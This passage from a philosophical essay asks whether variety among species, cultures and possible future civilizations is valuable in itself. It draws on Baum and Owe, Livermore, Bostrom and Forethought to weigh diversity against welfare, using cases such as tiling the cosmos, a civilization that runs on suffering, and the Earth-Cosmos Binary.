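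The debate over the screwworm is about the value of a species rather than the value of variety. If variety were the only reason to keep the screwworm, Sober's objection would leave very little reason to keep it. That objection is much weaker when there are only a few kinds, so a defender of variety cannot dismiss the loss of a harmful civilization as easily as the loss of a harmful fly.

### Can making people sick add variety?

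The philosophers Mathieu Bouville and Sahotra Sarkar, whom Baum and Owe discuss, argue that more diversity can make things worse. We could increase diversity by adding sick or stupid people to a population that is mostly healthy and clever, or by making some people in a rich population poor. Suppose a town has 90 healthy people and 10 sick ones. If we count the healthy and the sick as two completely different kinds, the town's Rao-Stirling score is 0.18. If 40 of the healthy people fall ill, the score rises to 0.50, but nobody would call this an improvement.

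Baum and Owe reply with their distinction between amounts and kinds, since people in these examples differ only in how much they have of something. They also try to separate wealth from its usefulness by comparing a policy that produces two rich families with one that produces a rich family and a poor one, where all four families are equally happy. The first policy is then no longer obviously better. The second might even be preferable because people would find happiness in more than one way, though the difference in wealth would be only a means to that variety.

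Their other reply is that the result depends on how we measure diversity. If the two families are the kinds and money is divided between them, an equal division is more diverse on Stirling's definition because it is more balanced. The result was the opposite in the town example because the kinds were health and sickness. This supports Heyd's claim that we must choose our categories before we can say which group is more diverse.

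Distinguishing amounts from kinds answers the examples about wealth fairly well, but not every version of the objection, because illness also comes in kinds. A town where thirty people have malaria, thirty have cholera and thirty have leprosy has more kinds of illness than a town where ninety people have malaria. If everyone suffers equally, few of us would think the first town better because of its variety. To explain why, we need to say something about variety among bad things.

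Bouville's prison example also involves kinds, in this case men and women. Since most prisoners are men, we could make prisons more diverse by locking up more women. Baum and Owe agree that diversity would be a bad reason to imprison anyone, and conclude that other values can outweigh it. Releasing men until the numbers balanced would increase diversity just as much. Variety alone gives no reason to choose one method over the other, so anyone who values it needs other values to decide how to pursue it.

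### Diversity among hostage-takers

The legal scholar Patrick Shin, whose argument Baum and Owe also discuss, imagines armed bank robbers who take hostages. He thinks it would be absurd to care whether the robbers, or their hostages, were racially diverse. He says the same of a group of donors who pay for disaster relief. His argument is roughly this:

1. If racial diversity were intrinsically valuable, it would be valuable in every group that has it.
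2. It has no value among bank robbers, hostages or donors.
3. So it is not intrinsically valuable, and it matters only in certain settings, such as education.

Baum and Owe accept premise 1 but doubt premise 2. They imagine that only violent bank robbers can enter their capsule, and that the robbers' lives inside will go equally well whatever the group's racial mix. They would regret that only robbers could survive, but they would still prefer a racially diverse group.

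It would be absurd to think about the mix of people during a robbery, because lives are at stake. It would also be absurd to admire the bank's ceiling at that moment, even if the ceiling were beautiful, so the absurdity doesn't show that the mix has no value. But Shin's example of the donors involves no such emergency, and many people will share his indifference there.

Premise 1 is also open to doubt. It holds on the Moorean conception of intrinsic value, but on Morrow's weak conception, intrinsic value can depend on context, as it does for Napoleon's hat. Someone could therefore agree with Shin about the robbers and still value diversity for its own sake in a school or a city. Similarly, variety among civilizations might be valuable for its own sake when they are peaceful but not when they are allied conquerors. But anyone who holds this view must explain why the peaceful setting gives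 variety this value.

### Are three kinds of agony worse than one?

In another version of the capsule, three people must go in, and each will feel pain so terrible that it would be better for them not to exist. They can all have the same kind of pain, or each can have a different kind. Baum and Owe find this choice hard, but they tentatively prefer one kind of pain, because it may be bad for a kind of pain to exist at all, in which case fewer kinds would be better. They add that we have little practice thinking about variety among bad things, so our intuitions about it may be unreliable.

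Habit may explain some of this preference for one kind of pain over several. In ordinary life, doctors can treat three cases of one disease more easily than one case each of three diseases. We might keep the preference even when we know that no treatment is possible.

Livermore values variety among experiences, but only among those that are good for the person who has them. If every rare experience counted, replacing someone's good but common life with an unusual kind of misery could make the world better. He rejects this as a kind of sadism. His restriction leaves open whether variety in suffering makes things better, makes them worse or makes no difference.

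Livermore gives no figures, but to see how the options differ, suppose each person's pain has a value of −10 and each kind of pain beyond the first changes the total by 6 points.

| How variety in suffering counts | Three people, one kind of pain | Three people, three kinds | Four people, one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a good | −30 | −18 | −40 |
| As an evil | −30 | −42 | −40 |
| Not at all | −30 | −30 | −40 |

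The first option rewards inventing new tortures. The second fits the tentative preference for one kind of pain, but here it also implies that three people suffering different kinds of agony is worse than four people suffering the same kind, so we would have to let a fourth person suffer to keep the suffering uniform. A smaller penalty for variety avoids this result with these numbers, but the problem returns when the fourth person's pain is mild enough.

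Livermore chooses the third option, partly because it implies that more people suffering is always worse than fewer, if each suffers equally. Critics of a similar theory about single lives call it arbitrary to let repetition reduce the value of pleasures but not the badness of pains. He replies that treating the two differently needs no more justification than treating them alike, since we want to maximize pleasure and minimize pain. His choice seems right, because a person in agony has just as much to complain about when others feel the same. His choice also explains why a town gains nothing from having a variety of diseases.

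### A culture and its practices

For centuries, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet so tightly that the bones broke, and many women could barely walk. Reformers campaigned against the practice from the late nineteenth century, and within a few decades it had nearly disappeared, while Chinese culture carried on. Chinese culture is valuable, but that doesn't mean every part of it, including foot-binding, was valuable too.

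Patten's account supports the distinction, because it allows a culture to abandon a practice and still continue, as French-speaking Quebec did. Members of a culture also seldom agree about a practice. When someone defends an oppressive custom in the name of a culture, we should ask whether the people it oppresses had any say in defining that culture. UNESCO's declaration also puts human rights first.

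However, ending a harmful practice can also end something valuable that depends on it. When missionaries forbade initiation among the Lardil, they also ended Damin, the ceremonial language that initiates learned. People who want to end a cruel practice should find out what else depends on it, and the culture's own members usually know best.

Sparta is a harder case. Its citizens could spend their lives training for war because the helots, a subject people, farmed their land. If the helots had gone free, the citizens would have had to work, and much of what made Sparta distinctive would have disappeared. Wanting Sparta to continue as it was therefore means wanting the helots to remain subject, though one can still admire Spartan poetry without wanting that.

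### A civilization that runs on suffering

Wild nature also depends partly on suffering, since predators live by killing. Livermore imagines a Managed Nature Program that feeds predators a vegetarian diet, gives them toys that behave like prey, and limits other animals' numbers with contraceptives. Suppose better farm rules cost $1,000 for each unit of animal suffering they prevent, and the programme costs less. Livermore thinks we might still prefer the farm rules, because managing wild animals could half-domesticate them and make their experiences less varied. A reasonable objection might be that prey would have to suffer to preserve this variety. The objection would be stronger if somebody had designed the system that hurt them.

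Suppose there are five civilizations, each of a different kind. Four have a billion members each, and every member has one unit of welfare. The fifth is a digital society with ten million rulers, who also have one unit each, and a billion conscious workers, who have −1 each. The workers are in constant pain because pain makes them work faster. The rulers create music and architecture that exist nowhere else. The society's total welfare is 10 million minus 1 billion, or −990 million. We can ask whether a future with all five civilizations is better than one in which the fifth never existed, leaving aside the question of who may interfere.

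The answer depends on which of three rules we follow.

**Variety always counts, but other things can outweigh it.** On this rule, the fifth society makes the future better only if the variety it adds is worth more than 990 million units, almost as much as the whole welfare of one of the good societies. Few people would value variety so highly. But the society's distinctiveness still counts in its favour, and counts for more when there are fewer other kinds. By the logarithmic formula used earlier, a fifth kind adds about 2,200 times as much variety as a ten-thousandth kind, so a cruel civilization would be easier to excuse simply because few other kinds existed. If variety in kinds of pain counts too, the rulers would make the future better in one respect by inventing new kinds.

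**Variety counts only among kinds above a moral threshold.** On this view, the fifth society's suffering makes the future worse, and its distinctiveness does nothing to offset that. This matches most people's reaction, but the threshold is hard to set. If we require good lives on average, a society can pass even when a small minority suffers terribly. If we require that nobody suffer serious injustice, hardly any culture in human history passes. A single cut-off also means that a slight improvement could make all of a society's distinctiveness count at once. We could avoid this by giving a society's distinctiveness more weight the better the society is, but we would then have to say how much.

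We also have to decide what the threshold applies to. Livermore's version applies it to experiences, so the rulers' unusual pleasures would still add variety, but the workers' pain would not. Someone who finds this disturbing might exclude pleasures that depend on other people's suffering. If the threshold applies to whole societies, it excludes the rulers' music too. If it applies to practices and works, it could include the music and exclude the forced labour, much as we can admire Spartan poetry without approving of Sparta.

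**Variety matters only as a means to other goods.** The fifth society might teach its neighbours a new building technique or serve as a warning, but these benefits would have to be enormous to make up for a billion lives of pain. Livermore mentions a related possibility, that variety is only a sign of a good society, because free people choose different ways of life. The workers did not choose theirs, so the fifth society's unusual character would not be a sign of anything good.

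| Rule | Does the fifth society's distinctiveness count for it? | Varied or uniform future, if welfare is equal | Work that variety does by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always counts | Yes, though suffering probably outweighs it | Varied | Most |
| Counts above a threshold | No, unless parts of it pass | Varied, if enough of the kinds pass | Some, among acceptable kinds |
| Counts only for other goods | Only through its benefits | No preference, unless variety brings some further good | None |

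The third rule is the safest against harmful kinds, but it avoids the problem by giving up the claim that variety is good in itself. The choice between the other two depends on what we would regret if the fifth society freed its workers and became exactly like one of its neighbours. If we would regret the loss of a kind of civilization as such, even while being very glad that the pain had stopped, we accept the first rule. The second rule, applied to works and practices, is enough if we would regret only the loss of the music.

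The second rule, in a graded form, seems better. It supports the varied future in the original choice, where the civilizations are good, and it doesn't treat a new form of cruelty as a contribution. It also fits the argument that a world with more kinds of good things is better, which gives no reason to want more kinds of bad ones. Its main drawback is that those who use it need an account of which kinds are good enough, which they can't get from the value of variety.

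### Moral views that one thinks mistaken

People who disagree about morality may also disagree about which civilizations pass the threshold. This disagreement might itself be a valuable kind of variety. Baum and Owe point out that moral views often include views about intrinsic value, so anyone who values moral diversity for its own sake finds intrinsic value in there being different views about intrinsic value. They find this plausible, since such disagreement could be part of what makes human society beautiful. But people who are confident in their own moral views will think that those who disagree are pursuing worse aims, or even immoral ones.

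Someone who believes that torture is wrong can't think that a society which approves of it has merely found another good way to live. This difficulty hardly arises for other sorts of variety. An English speaker can be glad that others speak Hopi without thinking that they have made a mistake. Baum and Owe cite a 2003 study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who found that people treat moral diversity differently from other kinds of diversity. The study is evidence about people's attitudes, which could be wrong, but the difficulty gives people a good reason to treat moral diversity differently.

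Civilizations can have different values without disagreeing about what is right. The civilization that valued solitude and its playful neighbour, for example, could each regard the other's way of life as good. We can value that variety without wanting anybody to be mistaken. When views conflict, the best reason to want several is usually that our own may be wrong. A developer who could give every new digital society the moral views that seem correct today would also spread any errors in them, and there might be no society left that would notice. This is a strong reason to keep some disagreement, but it belongs under the third rule, because we would be valuing different views as a way of finding the truth.

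Whether people act on their views also matters. Baum and Owe would prefer people with different moral views in their capsule, though they suspect that the difference would matter little there. A civilization has far more power to act on its beliefs. In a varied future, one civilization might believe that variety is worthless and that everyone should live in the single best way. Someone who values moral diversity for its own sake has a reason to welcome this view, but a strong reason to hope that the civilization never acts on it.

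## How much should variety count when a whole cosmos is at stake?

A civilization that thought everyone should live in the single best way could do little to bring that about from one planet, but with powerful enough machines it might fill every reachable star system with copies of itself. Anyone who values variety for its own sake would then have to say how many good lives they would give up for it.

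### Is more variety always better?

Baum and Owe imagine a "maximization box" that makes whatever is put inside it as diverse as possible. It can hold a rainforest or the whole Milky Way. Using the box takes no effort and changes nothing else about the contents, including how useful their diversity is. If diversity is good in itself, should we put everything in the box?

Baum and Owe are torn over whether more diversity is always better. If diversity is good, more of it seems better, but a collection can be too disjointed as well as too monotonous, just as a painting can be too messy or too plain. They lean towards more diversity, without much confidence, because they distrust their own preference for a moderate amount. Very diverse systems often work badly in real life, and we may carry that caution over to an imagined box where the problem doesn't arise. The preference may also be aesthetic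 rather than moral. And people can hardly picture an extremely diverse system, so our unease may only reflect the limits of our imagination.

These doubts are reasonable, but if we can't picture such a system, we should also distrust any feeling that it would be wonderful. And people who value diversity for its beauty, as Yee does, can't easily dismiss arguments from beauty that support moderation.

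McShane's example of a world too biodiverse to have any unity is a reason to limit how much variety counts. Baum and Owe reply that the harm comes from ecosystems that stop working. Their reply is even stronger for civilizations around different stars, because those societies don't have to work together, and a strange society a hundred light-years away wouldn't disrupt the others. But if a lack of unity is bad in itself, distance makes it worse, and ten thousand societies that could never understand one another would lack unity on a larger scale than McShane's world.

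Baum and Owe's ideas about how members of a group should be connected suggest a partial remedy. In a group of three, they would link every member to every other, but in a large group they would leave some links out, so that some members had many and others few. A future arranged this way might have clusters of societies in close contact and a few isolated ones, which would give it some unity without making it uniform.

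### Is there a duty to manufacture new kinds?

If more variety is better, people could do good by inventing new kinds of things. In 2013 Joachim Boldt asked whether we have a moral obligation to synthesize organisms to increase biodiversity. According to Baum and Owe, he discusses two reasons for valuing the variety of life, which are the awe it inspires and the kinship between living things. He considers awe a reason to protect existing variety but not to create more, while kinship could be a reason to do either. Baum and Owe object that neither reason explains why diversity in general would be good in itself, since awe depends on an observer and the members of many diverse collections have no kinship.

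Kinship would also limit which civilizations we had reason to make. Minds that learned from human writing would be relatives of ours in some sense, but minds that shared nothing with us might not be. So kinship gives us the least reason to make the civilizations that would add the most variety.

A more general argument comes from the research group Forethought, whose draft on the Saturation View observes that some things seem to have special value because they exist at all. The first *David* mattered more than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. We can extend the argument to civilizations:

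1. Some good things have a special value when they first come into existence, which later copies don't add again.
2. A good civilization of a wholly new kind would be one of these things.
3. So we have a reason to create it.

The draft also mentions the old "Principle of Plenitude", which holds that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create many kinds of worthwhile life instead of only the best kind. That principle suits a creator with unlimited resources. As Forethought notes in its replies to critics, God could choose between a good life of a new kind and nothing, whereas people will have to choose between a good life of a new kind and an even better one of a familiar kind.

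A reason to create a civilization is also much weaker than a duty to create it. Nobody is wronged if a possible civilization is never built. If its members would be conscious, its founders would owe them good lives, and adding a missing kind of civilization would not excuse giving them bad ones. A duty to build every possible kind would also have no natural end, since even the number of languages people could speak is practically unlimited, as Baum and Owe note. We would need to explain when another kind is no longer worth creating.

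### The genie and the tiles

The maximization box has no costs, so Baum and Owe turn to their cosmic genie to compare variety with other values. The genie must obey the laws of physics, but it faultlessly carries out whatever moral theory people choose. This sets aside the common worry that an advanced AI told to maximize happiness might cover the cosmos with smiley faces, so Baum and Owe can focus on what we should ask for if the machine works.

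People who value only wellbeing would probably have to ask for tiling, as long as the best arrangement of matter in one place is also the best everywhere else. That might not hold if very large structures work better than small ones. Baum and Owe mention "Jupiter brains", computers the size of planets, as a possible alternative to tiles. The best tile might also be bigger than one mind. A reader commenting on Forethought's replies suggested that if good relationships require people who differ, the genie would have to copy whole communities. The reader also doubted that endless copies of an improved Earth would be obviously worse than a more mixed universe.

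Tiling is a problem for non-utilitarians too. Someone who wanted ecosystems to flourish as much as possible could end up favoring many copies of the single best forest, unless their theory also valued biodiversity across the whole cosmos.

Baum and Owe disagree about what to ask the genie for. One would have it maximize everything else of value first and use diversity only to break ties. The other would give diversity a small weight of its own and accept slightly less of the other values to get more of it. Both think diversity should not matter much when other values are at stake.

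### One star system in a million

Suppose the genie has 100 billion star systems to fill, about the lowest common estimate for the number of stars in the Milky Way. It could fill them all with copies of the best civilization, or reserve one system in a million for civilizations that differ from it and from each other. The reserve would hold 100,000 different civilizations and reduce the total value by at most a millionth, compared with tiling everything. If lives in the reserve went half as well as lives in the tiles, the loss would be half a millionth.

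An author who uses diversity only as a tiebreaker must refuse to reserve even one star system for variety, because on that rule any loss of other value, however small, outweighs any gain in variety. This author would allow variety only where two designs were exactly equally good, or where the best design could not be built, perhaps around stars too dim to power it. Exact ties should be rare, so in practice the rule would lead to an almost uniform cosmos.

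The number of lives at stake makes this position less stubborn than it looks. If each tiled system supports ten billion excellent lives, 100,000 systems support a quadrillion. Even if lives in a reserve of that size went only 1 per cent less well, the loss would equal the welfare of ten trillion excellent lives.

The author who gives diversity a small weight may accept the reserve, depending on the weight and on how variety grows. Baum and Owe give no figures. Suppose, as in the earlier formula, that variety grows with the natural logarithm of the number of kinds, and that each unit of variety is worth a millionth of the fully tiled value. The table gives all amounts in millionths of that value, on the assumption that reserved systems produce none of it.

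| Reserved civilizations | Cost | Value of the variety | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| 200,000 | 2 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| 1 million | 10 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 million | 20 | 14.5 | −5.5 |

The first 100,000 civilizations add 11.5 and subtract 1. The second 100,000 also subtract 1 but add only 0.7, so the genie should stop after the first 100,000. In general, if there are *N* systems and each unit of variety has weight *w*, reserving *n* systems changes the total by *w* ln(*n* + 1) − *n*/*N*. This change is largest when *n* is about *wN*, so the best share of the cosmos to reserve is about *w*. Someone whose weight was 1 per cent would reserve a billion systems.

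We can expect something like this levelling off because designers would probably run out of very different ways of life before they ran out of stars, so later civilizations would tend to resemble earlier ones. But if each new civilization were just as unlike the rest and added just as much value, there would be no reason to stop partway. The genie should then fill the cosmos with different civilizations if one of them was worth more than the tile it replaced, and otherwise make none.

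The choice of diversity measure matters even more. Two systems drawn at random from this cosmos would almost always both hold the tile, so the Rao-Stirling score would be only 0.000002 even if all the kinds differed completely. Reserving a small share of the systems raises that score by about twice the share, so it is worthwhile only if a perfect score is worth more than half of the whole tiled value. Someone who wants a small weight on diversity to protect rare civilizations therefore has to count kinds, regardless of how common each is.

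Of the two rules, giving variety a small weight seems better. If variety is good for its own sake, it is odd to hold that all the variety in the universe could not justify giving up one moment of mild pleasure. But this rule settles little until we also decide how to measure variety and exactly how much weight to give it.

### Does value keep growing with resources?

The example assumed that twice as many tiled systems would be twice as good. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much of the achievable value an apparently wonderful future would realize. They use gambles to define how much better one future is than another. By their definition, the best futures are more than twice as good as some other future if a 50-50 gamble between a best future and near-term extinction is better than getting that other future for certain.

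One example is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion free and happy people live at any one time, with diverse cultures to choose from and an unspoiled Earth. Whether this is close to the best possible future depends on how value grows with resources. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) estimates that there are about 10²² accessible star systems. A happy society around one star achieves a tiny fraction of what was possible if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, but it might already be close to the maximum if value levels off.

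If value levels off as the genie tiles more of the cosmos, making room for variety sacrifices much less of it. Suppose the value of a future is tanh(10*s*), where *s* is the share of the cosmos that the genie tiles. This function rises steeply at first and then flattens just below 1. Tiling everything gives almost exactly 1, and tiling half gives 0.9999, so half the cosmos could go to different civilizations for a loss of less than one part in ten thousand. The author who uses variety only to break ties would still have to refuse this trade, because the function keeps rising.

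On the Saturation View, value levels off separately for each kind of experience. Forethought illustrates this with a square grid of nine cells, one for each type of experience. Welfare of one type lights up its own cell and its neighbours, and a cell that receives *x* units has brightness *x*/(*x* + 1), which is always below 1. A world with only one type can light at most six cells, so its value stays below 6, while a varied world can approach 9. By these rules, 600 units of welfare in a single type at the edge of the grid are worth about 5.9, while 60 units shared equally among the eight outer types are worth about 7.7.

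The two approaches give very different estimates of how bad tiling would be. With the small weight in the table, a fully tiled cosmos misses only about ten millionths of the value the genie could have achieved. On the nine-cell grid, it misses at least a third. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if diversity matters morally, a future of nearly identical lives "could lose out on almost all value". That warning depends on a theory like the Saturation View, because much less would be lost if variety added only a little value.

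*Beyond Existential Risk* raises two problems for any theory on which value levels off. First, what we should do here would depend on how much good exists elsewhere, so people might have to know about ancient societies or distant aliens before deciding whether to found a new colony. Second, although a ceiling on how good things can get is plausible, a limit on how bad they can get is not, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad.

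Anyone who thinks there is a limit to how good the future can be, but no limit to how bad, should hesitate before founding 100,000 experimental civilizations. If the future is already close to that limit, even a very successful civilization would add little, while one that depends on suffering could do enormous harm.

*Beyond Existential Risk* also describes a choice in which keeping variety means accepting a risk of extinction. In this scenario, small terrorist groups have gained the power to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, so the future would be worth 5 per cent less. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. But authoritarian control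 may account for most of the 5 per cent. If the government destroyed only variety, and variety was worth the 11.5 millionths in the table, avoiding the 1 per cent risk would matter nearly 900 times as much as keeping variety.

### Should people leave the cosmos as it is?

The genie treats the stars as raw material. Holmes Rolston, who defended the value of lineages, argued in 1986 for preserving natural value in the solar system, and Tony Milligan made a related case in 2015. In their paper on the Earth-Cosmos Binary, Baum and Owe describe this position as the view that natural processes have value even where nothing lives, because they are the creative forces behind everything that exists. Milligan and others add that imposing values from Earth on other worlds would be geocentric.

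A defender of variety could also argue that the cosmos is already varied, with volcanic moons, ringed giants and frozen plains, and that tiling would replace them all with one thing.

Baum and Owe reply that Earth, with all its life, is far more valuable than any other planet we know. It is almost unthinkable that turning Earth into a dead planet would be good, and they infer that turning dead planets into Earths would be. But making Earth like Mars would kill everything here, while leaving a lifeless Mars alone kills nothing, so the badness of the first change is weak evidence that making Mars like Earth would be good. Someone who thinks we have strong reasons to preserve things but only weak reasons to create them could oppose changing either planet.

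Still, preservationists have to explain why people should leave *every* barren world alone. By Sober's arithmetic, altering a few thousand of the galaxy's 100 billion systems would hardly reduce its natural variety. Preservationists could answer, as Rolston did about species, that each world has value as a product of its own history, but then they would need to argue that the history of a lifeless world can outweigh the lives it might support.

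### Should people spread life?

Other writers want to carry life and its variety beyond Earth. Randolph and McKay proposed an ethic of protecting and expanding the richness and diversity of life in 2014, and Mautner favours seeding other worlds with living things. Owe (2022), in *Greening the Universe*, makes an ecocentric case for expansion, which means that she values the living Earth as a whole as well as the creatures in it. Her main argument is roughly this:

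1. Earth's living systems and their continuing history are good in themselves.
2. That history can't go on forever on Earth, which will become uninhabitable as the sun grows hotter, if no catastrophe comes first.
3. Life spread across many worlds could continue for much longer and take many more forms.
4. Value counts equally wherever and whenever it exists.
5. So people should work towards spreading Earth's living systems into space.

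Owe doesn't think sending microbes is enough, because although they might keep life going, a great diversity of life can flourish only in large and complex environments. She wants people either to make some planets habitable or to build Earth-like habitats, while leaving billions of planets as they are. She hopes for many distinct worlds that all belong to the story that began on Earth, and she asks how a future with only one form of being could be better than one with trillions.

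This position has a better answer to tiling than most, because it values both variety and inheritance. Its implications for a digital civilization are less clear. Owe welcomes hybrids of biology and technology and thinks future life may look nothing like ours, so a digital society could count as continuing Earth's story if it grew out of it. If its designers borrowed nothing from Earth, her argument would give little reason to create it.

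The most serious objection is that life brings suffering. A copy of Earth's wild nature would include parasites and starvation, and a thousand copies would include a thousand times as much of both. Owe lists reducing suffering in such worlds as one of the challenges. *The Reified Referent* warns that valuing variety may be dangerous for those who care most about reducing suffering, because it can encourage a wider range of experiences, including worse ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on some suffering-focused views, settling other star systems would be a catastrophe however people divided them up. The objection does not rule out spreading life, but it is a strong reason to spread only living systems whose inhabitants would have good lives, and nobody yet knows how to build such systems.

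### Keeping Earth and reshaping the rest

Baum and Owe propose an "Earth-Cosmos Binary," which would keep Earth for existing life and optimize the rest of the cosmos. The proposal leaves open where to draw the boundary, what to optimize for outside it, and what to do inside it.

Baum and Owe recommend it chiefly as a compromise in which each side gives up very little. Life from Earth has hardly affected anything beyond the solar system, apart from sending five probes toward interstellar space. The Milky Way is only one of at least 100 billion galaxies, so people could preserve all of it and still leave nearly everything else for the optimizers. Nick Bostrom made a similar suggestion in 2014, under which most of the accessible universe would become "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The compromise also provides insurance, because Earth would still exist if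 the optimization went wrong and filled the rest of the cosmos with smiley faces.

Critics can object that the proposal favours Earth merely because it is ours. If it would be better to turn a desert into a forest than to preserve the desert, it might also be better to turn Earth into whatever is best. Baum and Owe take this objection seriously and call their case strong but not definitive. One can reply by appealing to the bias towards existing things that Cohen defends, since keeping Earth sacrifices almost nothing under this proposal.

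For someone who values variety, the trouble lies outside the boundary. The simplest version of the Binary could produce one varied planet surrounded by endless tiles. Baum and Owe describe several variants that would do better, though they designed them mainly for other reasons:

- **Rings.** The optimizers may discover better methods as they move outward. Instead of replacing their earlier work, they could leave it and use the new methods only further out, so that each ring would preserve an earlier idea of the best.
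- **Slices.** Groups with different moral views could each optimize their own section of the cosmos.
- **Holes.** People could also preserve other inhabited or special places, leaving gaps like those in Swiss cheese.

None of these variants guarantees much variety. Each ring or slice could be uniform inside, in which case a thousand slices would contain only a thousand kinds of tile. But they show that respecting what already exists, or what other people believe, can produce variety even if nobody aims at it.

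### Dividing the cosmos between moral views

Baum and Owe suggest dividing the cosmos into slices because people may never agree about what is best, and fighting over the whole of it could be disastrous. *Beyond Existential Risk* says that groups might divide space roughly in proportion to the power they hold when settlement begins, and that this division might last because star systems may be easy to defend.

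Suppose ten groups receive equal shares of resources and each uses its share to build the civilization it thinks best. If value grows in proportion to resources, and only one group is right about what is valuable, the future might achieve little more than a tenth of what was possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses, without endorsing or rejecting, the idea that the best use of resources is over a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses. If that is true, the other nine shares are almost worthless. If value instead levels off as resources increase, one well-used share may achieve nearly all the value possible, provided that none of the other groups creates great suffering. Groups that believe value levels off can therefore be much more generous to their rivals.

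Dividing the cosmos is an inefficient way to get variety. Dividing it among ten groups produces ten kinds of civilization, and each group may think nine tenths of the cosmos has gone to waste. The reserve in the earlier example produced 100,000 kinds with the loss of only a millionth of the value. The better reasons for dividing the cosmos are that it could keep the peace and that no group can be sure its view is correct.

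A division may not even produce ten kinds. Forethought points out that many beings, each trying to live as well as possible, might all settle on the same best life. But if they also valued variety, they might all prefer an agreement to live differently from one another. Variety would then be a public good, like clean air, which everyone wants but nobody has enough reason to provide alone.

Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that if resources in space go to whoever arrives first, a few people with similar moral views may end up controlling most of them. Giving everyone alive at the time an equal share would avoid this, but some people would waste their shares or use them to do harm.

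A good outcome can be likely even if it is a narrow target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. A varied cosmos might also come about if enough people wanted one. Almost any division of space among groups could include the reserve, since each group would have to give up only a millionth of its share.

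## Would independent civilizations stay different, and who could protect them?

A reserve of 100,000 civilizations would keep its variety only if they didn't become alike and nobody overran them. People who run reserves on Earth can usually prevent both. In 1995 New Zealand had 51 known kākāpō, large flightless parrots that cats and stoats had nearly wiped out. Rangers kept the survivors on islands without those predators, fitted them with radio transmitters and gave them extra food. There are now more than 200.

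The kākāpō rescue depended on three conditions that conservationists rarely have to mention. The rangers were much stronger than the parrots and could keep out most threats. The parrots did not bargain with their rescuers or fight back. The species already existed, so nobody had to decide what it should be like.

Heyd thinks variety can guide our conduct only where we have some power over it. We can't change the variety of lifeless matter in the universe, and a painter who changes the variety in a picture harms nobody. Species and cultures lie between these two cases, because people can now destroy or preserve their variety, though preserving it requires some sacrifice.

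Perhaps nobody would have that power over civilizations. A company that owned the computers running a young digital society could protect it, or switch it off, more easily than rangers can manage a parrot. But a society with its own star and factories might be as strong as any guardian, and a guardian a hundred light-years away would learn of an attack a century after it happened. Even the Earth-Cosmos Binary needs somebody strong enough to enforce the boundary.

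Few civilizations would be as passive as an endangered parrot. A civilization could refuse protection, demand payment for accepting it, or prepare an attack behind a border that others had promised to respect. It could also defend itself and make treaties, so it might need a guardian less than the parrot does.

Old civilizations would at least give a guardian something to preserve, though they would keep changing. The founders of a new civilization would have nothing yet to preserve and would have to choose how different to make it. Any later protector would have to decide which changes were growth and which were damage.

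### Isolation and competition

When the Isthmus of Panama closed about three million years ago, it divided populations of snapping shrimp between two oceans. When biologists paired shrimp from opposite coasts, hardly any pairs produced young. Isolated populations tend to diverge because they face different conditions and chance changes in one no longer spread to the others.

Competition can reduce variety. In the 1930s the Russian biologist G. F. Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, on the same food. Each did well alone, but when he put them together, one died out. A different pair survived together because the two species fed in different parts of their tube. Competition is therefore hardest on rivals that live in the same way, and it can favor species that live differently. Separate lineages can also become alike when they face similar demands. On several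 Caribbean islands, *Anolis* lizards have independently evolved much the same set of forms, including short-legged ones on twigs and long-legged ones on tree trunks.

Cultures evolve differently from lizards because people copy their neighbours. *Cultural Evolution*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research study, proposes that migration and social change left people with inherited habits that no longer suited their circumstances. It suggests that parents then adapted what they passed on, ideas spread between groups, and selection favoured some traits over others.

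Distances of light-years would slow the spread of ideas but not stop it. A society could broadcast its whole culture to a distant neighbour, and an unimaginative neighbour might copy everything it received. Isolated societies also grow apart only if something causes them to change, and digital societies that protected their values from drift would have few sources of change.

### Will competition leave room for hobbies?

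Competition within a digital society could be much faster than anything in biology. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how it might go wrong:

1. People learn to run human minds as software, which can copy itself almost instantly.
2. These minds find it cheaper to buy skills than to have them, so they hire separate modules for arithmetic, for language and even for personal decisions.
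3. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so more and more of them follow it.
4. Minds that prefer to do things for themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient and lose out.
5. In the end the economy is rich and intricate, but nobody in it is conscious.

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only dull work, because humour, games and friendship no longer help anyone compete. He uses both scenarios to weaken our confidence that evolution will keep producing things we value, but he doesn't predict either one.

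He worries about losing conscious and enjoyable lives, so applying his argument to variety extends it. The common standard in step 3 would clearly reduce variety. But his unconscious economy might contain many sorts of complex structure, and Baum and Owe could find some value in that variety, though Livermore would find none.

Bostrom distinguishes dying out from falling behind. Suppose a society that spends freely on festivals starts with 99 per cent of all wealth, and a joyless rival has the rest. The festive society's wealth grows by 1 per cent a year and the rival's by 2 per cent. After a thousand years the festive society is about 21,000 times richer than it was, but its share has fallen to half a per cent. If what matters is that its way of life survives, little has gone wrong. Bostrom still calls this sort of outcome a disaster, because the rival has used up resources that could have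 supported better lives. He also doubts that a society with so small a share could keep its property for long.

He also gives a reason to expect some survivors. Unlike plants, the competitors can form alliances, and advanced minds might be able to prove that they will never change sides. If a war began, rival coalitions would compete for allies, and some of the hobbyists could join the winning side in return for permanent security.

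In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that if nothing can travel faster than light, evolutionary selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier of space behave, including where they settle, how long they stay and how many new ships they launch. Descendants of the colonists who moved on fastest would then occupy the frontier, whatever the first settlers believed. Hanson (2008) adds that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, and notes that coordination in nature is only local.

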